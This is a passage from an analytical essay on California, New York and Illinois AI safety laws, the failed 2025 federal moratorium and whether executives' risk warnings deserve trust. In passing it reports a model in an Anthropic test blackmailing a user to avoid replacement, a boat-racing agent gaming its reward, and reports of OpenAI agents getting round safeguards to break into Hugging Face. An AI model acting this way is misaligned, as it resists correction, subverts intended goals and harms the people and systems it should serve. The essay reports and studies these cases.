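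Amodei's most useful point for Wiener was about promises like Anthropic's. He wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all adopted safety policies, but some companies had not, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its policy or its test results. In saying this, he was admitting that the public should not simply take his own company's word. He also stood to gain from a law that held less careful competitors to the same standard.

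A day later, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, sent the third letter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that OpenAI and other developers had "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They argued that the bill differed mainly in making companies show the public that they were keeping their word. They alleged that OpenAI had once broken its word by releasing GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures.

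They also quoted Altman's warning that the worst case for AI could be "lights out for all of us", and contrasted his many calls for regulation with his company's lobbying. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote. They quoted Amodei less carefully. He had written that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", but they left out "likely" and "for companies like ours". The omission matters because much of the dispute was about companies unlike Anthropic.

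Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a statement backing the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, so employees there risked their careers by signing, which made their support closer to a statement against interest than most of what their chief executives have said.

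### "You asked for rules, so accept these"

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that Altman was being inconsistent. He had said that AI was dangerous and that the government should regulate it. SB 1047 would do that, and in important ways more gently than he had proposed. By their reasoning, he should have either supported the bill or admitted that he did not want regulation.

Of the three measures Sam Altman proposed in his 2023 Senate testimony, California's SB 1047 included only independent audits. It required no licence, and it let each company write its own safety plan instead of following an agency's standards.

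The usual reply is that wanting regulation in general does not commit anyone to a particular bill. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Fortune (2024) that there are sensible proposals for regulating AI, but "Unfortunately SB-1047 is not one of them". The reply is logically sound, since otherwise anyone who asked for a law would have to accept any law proposed. But anyone who makes it has to explain what is wrong with the bill in question, and OpenAI's explanations were uneven.

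OpenAI's main argument was that Washington should make the rules. This fits Altman's record of always addressing his requests to national governments. A year later, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* said the company had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines. It had consistently wanted the federal government to act, but Altman's reversal on licensing shows that its position on what that government should do had changed.

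A preference for a federal law also means little if Congress will not pass one. Amodei preferred federal action too, but he supported the state bill because he did not expect Congress to act. Kwon pointed to three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He said they would support a federal safety institute, give researchers access to computing resources and teach people about AI, but he did not mention any duty they would place on OpenAI.

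Windows Central's *Ex-OpenAI researchers claim Sam Altman's public support for AI regulation is a facade* quoted another of Altman's objections. He preferred an agency to rules written into a statute because "in 12 months, it will all be written wrong". That is a serious problem for a law that lists specific tests, but much less serious for SB 1047, which left the tests to the companies and created a state board that could update which models the bill covered. Kwon's letter had objected to that board's role. An OpenAI spokesman told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the former employees' "mischaracterization of our position".

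Critics outside OpenAI had a better objection. Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, all opposed the bill, and Fortune reported that opponents called its language vague and said developers feared liability for what customers did with their models. A company could oppose the bill on these grounds and still sincerely promise to test its models, and keep that promise, because it might not want a court to decide years later whether it had tested them well enough.

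But a company that takes this position should not offer its promise as a substitute for the law. It wants to remain free to fall short without legal consequences, and that freedom makes a voluntary commitment less reassuring to everyone else. The argument from inconsistency therefore works better against OpenAI's promises than against Altman's requests for regulation, which could mean almost anything. A promise to test is specific enough to compare with a clause in a bill.

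At best, the argument discredits an opponent. It is no reason to think that SB 1047 was well drafted, and it does not apply to people such as Ng and Li, who were not defending a company's promises.

### Newsom's veto

The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. IBM's Christina Montgomery had made a similar argument to senators in 2023, when she called for "precision regulation". Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

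Newsom vetoed the bill without adopting OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not mention the companies' promises or any executive's warning, or say whether he agreed with Wiener's months-long argument that the bill asked for nothing new.

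In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were real and growing. He called their commitments admirable but said such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group with two others. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener turned some of its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

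SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the bill's requirements and reproduces Anthropic's letter of support, in which the company wrote, "we publish our Responsible Scaling Policy, detailing how we evaluate and mitigate risks". This had been a voluntary commitment, but SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework of this kind. Importantly, the developer must follow the framework as well as publish it.

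Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, but skips the test to release a model before a competitor does. Without the law, the company might suffer some bad publicity for breaking its promise. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the company failed to follow its own framework. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. If it says there that it ran the test, it has probably broken a separate ban on materially false statements. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing such risks from retaliation if they report the company to the attorney general.

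The promise is still weaker than it looks, because the company decides what goes into its framework. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. A company can also legally rewrite its framework, even to drop a promise to pause development, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, equal to 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

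*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, overstated the law's reach when it claimed that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", at least if that means the commitment to test. The law requires companies to follow whatever safety policy they currently publish. That is less than Wiener had asked for in 2024, but it directly addresses Amodei's complaint that nothing stopped a company from misleading people about its policy.

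### Where executives appear in the record of SB 53

Wiener quoted no executive in his statement for the committee's analysis. Newsom (2025) quoted none either in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, where he relied on the experts' report and did not mention the companies' promises. The official announcement, California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quoted Newsom, Wiener and the leaders of the expert group, but nobody from an AI company.

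The committee's staff did cite executives, mostly as background. They wrote that Altman had said artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, could be "a few thousand days" away. In the blog post they cited, Altman was writing about superintelligence, a bigger claim, and said only that it was possible. They relied on a website's round-up of chief executives' predictions for the view that Amodei expected it sooner. They also cited the 2023 extinction statement and said that fear of losing control of AI was one reason people had signed it, though the statement does not mention control.

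Wiener returned to the companies' promises at the committee's hearing on September 11, 2025. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked him what disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Wiener listed weapons and attacks on banks and the electric grid, and said these concerns had "sort of come out from the labs". He told her the companies had all committed to take safety steps: "They've all made those commitments, which is great." Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, had claimed only that "many companies" had done so. Billen's claim was easier to defend, because Amodei had written a year earlier that some companies still had no such policy.

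The experts' report gave a different reason to care about what companies know. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. By this reasoning, if AI companies have the best information about the dangers of their models, the state should make them disclose it, whether or not their executives give warnings that people trust.

### Why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not

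The same senator cited companies' promises to argue for both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, in nearly the same words, and both bills went to the same governor. SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law, so the argument cannot explain the difference. Support among legislators also changed little. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the final votes on SB 53 as 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, close to those on SB 1047.

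The duties changed a great deal.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban; developers publish and follow their own framework |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped before passage |
| State oversight | New board with power to write rules | Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
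| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Wiener accepted many of these limits during negotiations in 2025. Earlier versions of SB 53 had required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, and covered developers with $100 million in revenue. Late amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

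The companies' positions had also shifted. Anthropic went from a hedged letter in 2024 to open support, and its lobbyist spoke for the bill at the hearing. The company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, and that without a law companies might weaken their safety programmes to compete. This is a more persuasive reason for a company to want regulation than public spirit alone. A company that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage against one that does not, so it benefits when the law requires both to test. The bill's main duties fall on Anthropic's largest competitors and spare start-ups, so although critics may call this regulatory capture, it is not the usual case of a big company burdening small ones.

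OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in writing, but the committee did not list it, Google or Meta among the new bill's opponents. Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms were taking no position. "I can't speak for them," Wiener said. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still wanted changes, though they thanked Wiener for those he had made.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed, does the same and adds a revenue threshold. The trade groups pointed this out and quoted the governor's own experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom probably signed the 2025 bill because it imposed much lighter duties, was based on a report he had commissioned, and had the support of one leading developer while the others stayed quiet. These changes came all at once, and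 Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws that year, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) quotes one of its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, as saying, "I take the tech companies seriously for what they think this could do." He then argued that the same abilities that might let AI cure diseases would let it help build a biological weapon.

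Bores could argue from the companies' advertising, without needing a warning from an executive. Critics who dismiss such warnings as theatre can't easily make the same objection here, because a company that denies the danger also plays down its product. But advertising is poor evidence of what a product can do, so Bores's argument shows only that AI will be dangerous if it becomes as powerful as the companies hope.

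The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, had better evidence. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* noted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of enabling beginners to make known biological threats. A release from Gounardes on the New York State Senate website links to OpenAI's safety report on two of its models. A company's account of its tests is more useful to a legislator than a chief executive's fears, because experts can examine the tests. Another release on the site, from Gounardes and Bores, links to Anthropic's essay *The case for targeted regulation*. Legislators can fairly cite such an essay for the view that some law is needed, but the company's reply to the argument from inconsistency applies here too, since a general case for regulation is not an endorsement of the RAISE Act.

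Industry groups replied similarly in a joint letter that R Street (2025) posted. They said they shared the goal of safe AI but considered the bill unworkable, and they objected in particular to its annual independent audits.

The RAISE Act became law on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. As in California, large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety plans, and must justify any changes within 30 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

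New York's law also became milder before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, the same as California's maximum.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside safety auditors, one of the duties that California had dropped. Representative Daniel Didech wrote the bill, and the governor signed it in July 2026. It is the first law in the country with this requirement, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

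Amodei's 2024 letter offers support for audits, although he had doubts about how California would run them. He wrote that many companies had detailed safety plans but that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to them. California punishes a company that breaks its plan or lies about it, but this works only if somebody finds out, and an auditor can check. But an audit also goes beyond what most companies had promised, so a sponsor who wants one cannot rely entirely on the claim that the law requires nothing new.

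Later in 2026, Wiener, Bores and Didech jointly asked the leading companies for another promise, this time to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models and let third parties verify that they kept to it. Their own laws require a developer to publish and follow a safety plan but do not limit how fast it can build the next model. The announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office did not quote any executive's warning, but cited reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

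## The 2025 fight over state AI laws and the charge of fear-mongering

In the spring of 2025, while Wiener and Bores were steering their bills through the California and New York legislatures, Republicans in Congress tried to bar every state from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei attacked the proposed moratorium in the New York Times in June, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. In October a White House adviser accused Amodei's company of using fear to win state rules that were hurting start-ups.

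### A ten-year ban inside a budget bill

In May 2025, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce put the moratorium on state AI laws into its part of President Trump's budget bill. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to the committee that the moratorium would help the United States win the global AI race and that Congress had done similar things before. In 1998 it stopped states and cities from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, and in 2004 it kept regulators from holding back the young human spaceflight industry. The 1998 law is the closer precedent, but it dealt only with taxes, while the moratorium would have blocked state laws on subjects including political deepfakes and the use of AI to set rents.

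Because the ban was in a budget bill, the Senate could pass it by a simple majority under a process called reconciliation, which does not allow filibusters. But the Byrd Rule requires everything in such a bill to affect the federal budget, and a ban on state AI laws does not obviously do so. On June 5 Cruz's Commerce Committee released a version that tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version on June 22, ML Strategies (2025) reported, so opponents had to win a vote instead of relying on a procedural ruling.

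### "Far too blunt an instrument"

Amodei's article appeared in early June, and The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quoted much of it. He found the motives for the state-law moratorium understandable, since inconsistent state laws might burden companies and weaken the country against China. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology he believed could fundamentally change the world within two years. Because Congress had no plan of its own, he wrote, the ban would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

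To show what was at stake, Amodei described a test of Anthropic's newest model. A user told the model that a newer one would soon replace it. The model, which had access to his emails, threatened to reveal his affair to his wife unless he changed his plans. "This scenario isn't fiction," Amodei wrote. The model did respond this way, but Anthropic had invented the situation, including the affair, to see what it would do. The test is good evidence that a model can behave this way under contrived pressure, but it says little about how often one would do so in ordinary use.

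Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to require AI developers to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks. In the meantime, states could pass similar laws, which the federal standard could later replace. So a senator could fairly quote him against the moratorium, but not in defence of state AI laws in general, because he wanted those laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency".

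Anthropic stood to lose fairly little from the position he took in his article, although the article looks like a statement against interest because the moratorium would have protected Anthropic and its competitors from state regulation. Anthropic already published its test results voluntarily, so the law he proposed would have burdened it less than it burdened competitors that did not.

### Who defeated the moratorium

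The senators who led the opposition did not quote Amodei or any other AI executive in their main public statements. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke on the Senate floor on June 3, shortly before the article came out. (*AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), in the Congressional Record, attributes the speech to Senator Merkley, but *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025), from Markey's office, contains the same passages.) Markey relied on a letter from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, and another from 40 state attorneys general. He talked about diet-drug advertisements aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that deny medical care to the elderly, and biased hiring software.

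Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, could have used the article at their press conference on June 18. In the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Cantwell describes a fraudster who posed as the actor Kevin Costner and charged people for a visit that never happened. Blackburn defended the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that protects singers and other artists from AI imitations of their voices. Her state's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, warned of ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". Amodei's request for outside checks on companies like his own would have suited that argument well, but Skrmetti did not mention it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025), Cantwell cited Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from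 Georgia, to show how broad the opposition was.

The closest a legislator came to using Anthropic's warning was on June 25, at a House hearing about competition with China. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, told the committee that the United States could win the race to powerful AI but also had to "get safety right" (Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him about the blackmail test. Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Congress Asks Better Questions*). Dunn was asking about the danger of AI, though, not arguing for state laws.

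Blackburn nearly saved the moratorium. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would exempt child-safety laws, among others, as long as they placed no "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI. A coalition of more than 130 organisations objected that many of these laws necessarily burden AI because legislators wrote them to deal with algorithms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects this and other responses. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had not consulted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, warned that even the ELVIS Act might fall outside the exemption. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

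The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Opposition to the moratorium was smaller than that margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had championed, MeriTalk reported, presumably because he knew he had lost. The budget bill passed 51 to 50, so a few Republicans could decide what went into it, and Blackburn and Hawley had come out against the moratorium before the deal. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4, according to Inside Privacy.

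The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that Cantwell credited the defeat to 17 Republican governors, the 40 attorneys general, and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The governors probably had the most influence on wavering Republican senators, because they belonged to the same party and had broadband money at stake. Federalism, the principle that states should be free to govern themselves, also gave conservatives a reason to oppose the moratorium without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. The child-safety groups seem to have mattered most at the end, when they attacked the compromise over the issue Blackburn cared about.

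Amodei's part was small by comparison, and the moratorium would very probably have failed without his article. The attorneys general and state lawmakers had written their letters before it appeared, and Markey had already complained that Republicans were blocking the states without offering a federal plan. The article did show that the industry was divided, a month after Cruz had presented four technology executives as unanimous. But according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Cruz blamed his defeat on China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", not on any AI executive.

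Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The following June, a Democrat and a Republican proposed a shorter override, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month Anthropic was still urging Congress not to block state laws until it had set federal standards (The American Bazaar, 2026). A Senate draft in September 2026 would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This is closer to the bargain Amodei had offered, in which federal rules replace state ones. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency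 Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported EPIC's campaign against every such attempt.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On October 13, 2025, Clark's newsletter carried the full text of "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*). He began with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". By contrast, Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature.

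Clark also made a more ordinary argument behind the metaphor. AI systems had kept gaining abilities for a decade as developers gave them more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle that would stop this. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they do not fully understand the result. The systems can also pursue goals that their makers never intended. His example was a program that played a boat-racing video game, which he and Amodei had studied at OpenAI in 2016. The program was supposed to win the race, but it could score more points by steering the boat in circles, repeatedly hitting the same target and setting the boat on fire. AI was now starting to write parts of the software used to build its successors, and Clark could not rule out that a future system would want to influence how its successor was designed.

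The boat example is good evidence that a program can follow its instructions and still defeat their purpose. The creature comparison is weaker. Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and Clark said he was sure that the pile of clothes was "coming to life". But he also said that his argument didn't depend on whether AI is self-aware, so it loses little without the creature.

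Clark was frightened, but his proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to make companies publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He also predicted "some crisis" and said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". His stated point was that governments should have the facts before the crisis arrives, though a suspicious reader could take the remark as a plan to exploit fear.

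The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks also believed the United States was in a race with China, the only other country with the talent and resources to win, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Most leading American AI companies are based there, so a California law does come close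 to being a national one.

Krishnan's complaint is easier to defend than Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation. Cantwell said that 24 states had passed AI laws in 2024, and her examples involved issues such as rents and fraud, which Anthropic's warnings hardly mentioned. Reason counted nearly 1,000 more state proposals in July 2025. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, but the rest of this activity needs other explanations.

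Nearly everyone in the quarrel had money at stake. Sacks came from a venture capital firm. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's attack, although he had warned that AI might kill everyone. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he compared the transparency that Anthropic wanted to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. He also feared that without such rules, governments would eventually overreact, as he believed they had with nuclear power. An AI company that expects such an overreaction has a good commercial reason to want light regulation early.

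### Amodei's written reply

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a reply that did not name him, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed ways Anthropic worked with the Trump administration, including a $200 million defence agreement, and twice praised Vice President JD Vance's remarks on AI. He wrote that the company had "respectfully disagreed" with only one proposal in the budget bill, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. He still preferred a single federal standard, but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

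He gave two answers to the charge of hurting start-ups. The first was that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The second was that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. But the second answer covers only start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models. A company bent on regulatory capture would be glad to see start-ups that train competing models struggle, so only the first answer applies to them.

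Amodei argued that the real threat to American leadership was the sale of advanced chips to Chinese data centers. He added that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

Amodei's statement replied in detail to the accusation of regulatory capture but hardly addressed the accusation of fear-mongering. He did not defend the warnings themselves or mention the blackmail test or Clark's creature. He dwelt instead on the growth of Anthropic's annual revenue rate from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and 404 Media thought the statement was "clearly designed to calm investors". He may have said little about the fears because Anthropic was trying to make peace with the White House and had little to gain from repeating them.

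### Do the warnings serve to burden small rivals?

Sacks was making the regulatory-capture version of the theatre objection. If lawyers and safety testers cost $5 million a year whatever a company's size, a company with $7 billion in revenue spends less than a tenth of one percent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million spends a quarter. Fifty different state laws widen that gap. The large company can benefit without lying about the danger, as long as it keeps the public worried enough to accept the rules.

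The exemptions are a strong reply where they apply, and the start-up in this example would be exempt from SB 53's main duties. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta should also have welcomed it if it protected the biggest companies from competition. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

But a law's threshold protects start-ups only from that law, and Amodei has since asked for more regulation. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for outside testing of powerful models and for a government power to block their release, modelled on aircraft certification. He would set the threshold by computing power, so the rules could cover a start-up with a very large model and little revenue. He also wrote that safety advocates had supported transparency laws partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the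 future", which Sacks could reasonably say he had suspected.

Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed rules would have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This restraint is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden rivals with paperwork, although he admits that nothing beyond transparency seemed politically possible anyway. Legislators can best judge the regulatory-capture objection one bill at a time, by asking who would pay. The objection is much weaker against SB 53 than it would be against a licensing requirement without exemptions.

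### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Other critics think the warnings are a sales pitch. An AI powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably also be useful to businesses, so the warnings promote the product to investors and customers while making the company seem responsible. Fortune reported that Anthropic has also drawn criticism for its habit of publicising its own models' lapses. In June 2026 a writer in The New Republic urged readers to see through the "religious bromides" that Amodei and Altman use about their companies, and rejected the idea that AI is "too magical for regular people to understand". The same writer wanted stringent regulation of AI products. A legislator can therefore agree that the warnings are advertising and still vote for a strict law, using evidence that doesn't come from the executives.

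The history of these warnings is evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. Altman wrote about extinction before he co-founded OpenAI, and Clark and Amodei published their study of the boat more than four years before Anthropic existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the technology companies freely. The paper also points out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, likewise dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative, which would be surprising if fear reliably sold AI.

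A company could still be repeating an old and sincere warning more loudly now because it is good for business. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the warnings have lost it the goodwill of the White House, which a company seeking only publicity would not choose to lose. That loss is real but easy to exaggerate. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. The government did later put the company on a national security blacklist, but The American Bazaar attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue also grew sevenfold during a year in which its leaders were warning people about AI. The loss of goodwill is some evidence that they mean what they say, but the warnings do not seem to have driven customers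 away.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), and the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, object that talk of future catastrophe distracts from what AI companies are doing now. Someone refused a job because of a faulty algorithm can name the company responsible and ask for a remedy, while nobody can yet sue over extinction. A legislator who spends a hearing on extinction has less time for the rejected applicant, and treats the company's chief executive as a safety expert instead of questioning him about the harm his company is accused of causing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who shares this view, doubts the credibility of people who switch from praising AI to warning about it while investing heavily in it.

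Swoboda and colleagues turned the objection into a formal argument so that they could test each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk, which they take to mean human extinction, increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from today's real harms.

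They reject most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. They argue that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because of their wealth and power, whether or not anyone is discussing extinction. They also note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047. They deny that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

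They identify gaps in the objection more convincingly than they disprove it. They offer the ChatGPT explanation because it is simpler, but they have not tested it, and their evidence on legislation comes from a few cases. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer too.

Two years after the extinction statement, when executives' warnings were widespread, the senators who won the fight over the state-law moratorium talked about fraud, artists and children. If anything, present harms crowded out the warnings in that debate, not the other way around. One vote cannot settle whether such warnings distract from present harms, and researchers have also run experiments to test whether they distract the public.

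### What a motive to exaggerate does to a warning

Even if critics proved that Anthropic profits from every warning it issues, that would not show that AI is safe. The hypothetical senator began with a 20 percent estimate of serious danger. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, hearing it gives her no evidence either way, and her estimate stays at 20 percent. It would fall only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and a profit motive alone gives no reason to think so.

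To lower her estimate, a critic needs evidence about AI itself. Sacks made an argument of this kind. According to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he saw AI improving gradually in a competitive market and thought that events had already disproved the predictions of doom and mass unemployment. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on Amodei's character. Its claim about gradual progress has held up poorly, since by mid-2026, as Amodei noted, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Whether faster progress also means greater danger is a separate question.

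Albergotti, who has spent years judging what companies say about themselves, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. He may well be right. In any case, anyone who discounts testimony because of the speaker's motives has to do so for both sides. Sacks's ties to start-ups and Clegg's job at Meta are reasons to give their reassurances less weight, but they aren't evidence that AI is dangerous.

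People who distrust a speaker can still use claims they can check independently. Outside researchers can give a model a similar set of emails and the same threat of replacement, and see whether it resorts to blackmail. If it does, Amodei's financial interests no longer matter. No similar test can show whether AI is, as Clark suggested, a creature coming to life. Dunn had asked Clark about the blackmail test in June, and what Sacks wrote in October did not make the result less worrying.

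## Dario Amodei's jobs forecast and the Hawley-Warner bill

In late May 2025, about a week before his article on the state-law moratorium, Amodei told Axios that AI could soon put a large share of young office workers out of a job. Outsiders can check this forecast against government statistics. That November, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited it in support of a bill that would require large employers to report how AI affects their staff.

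### What Amodei told Axios

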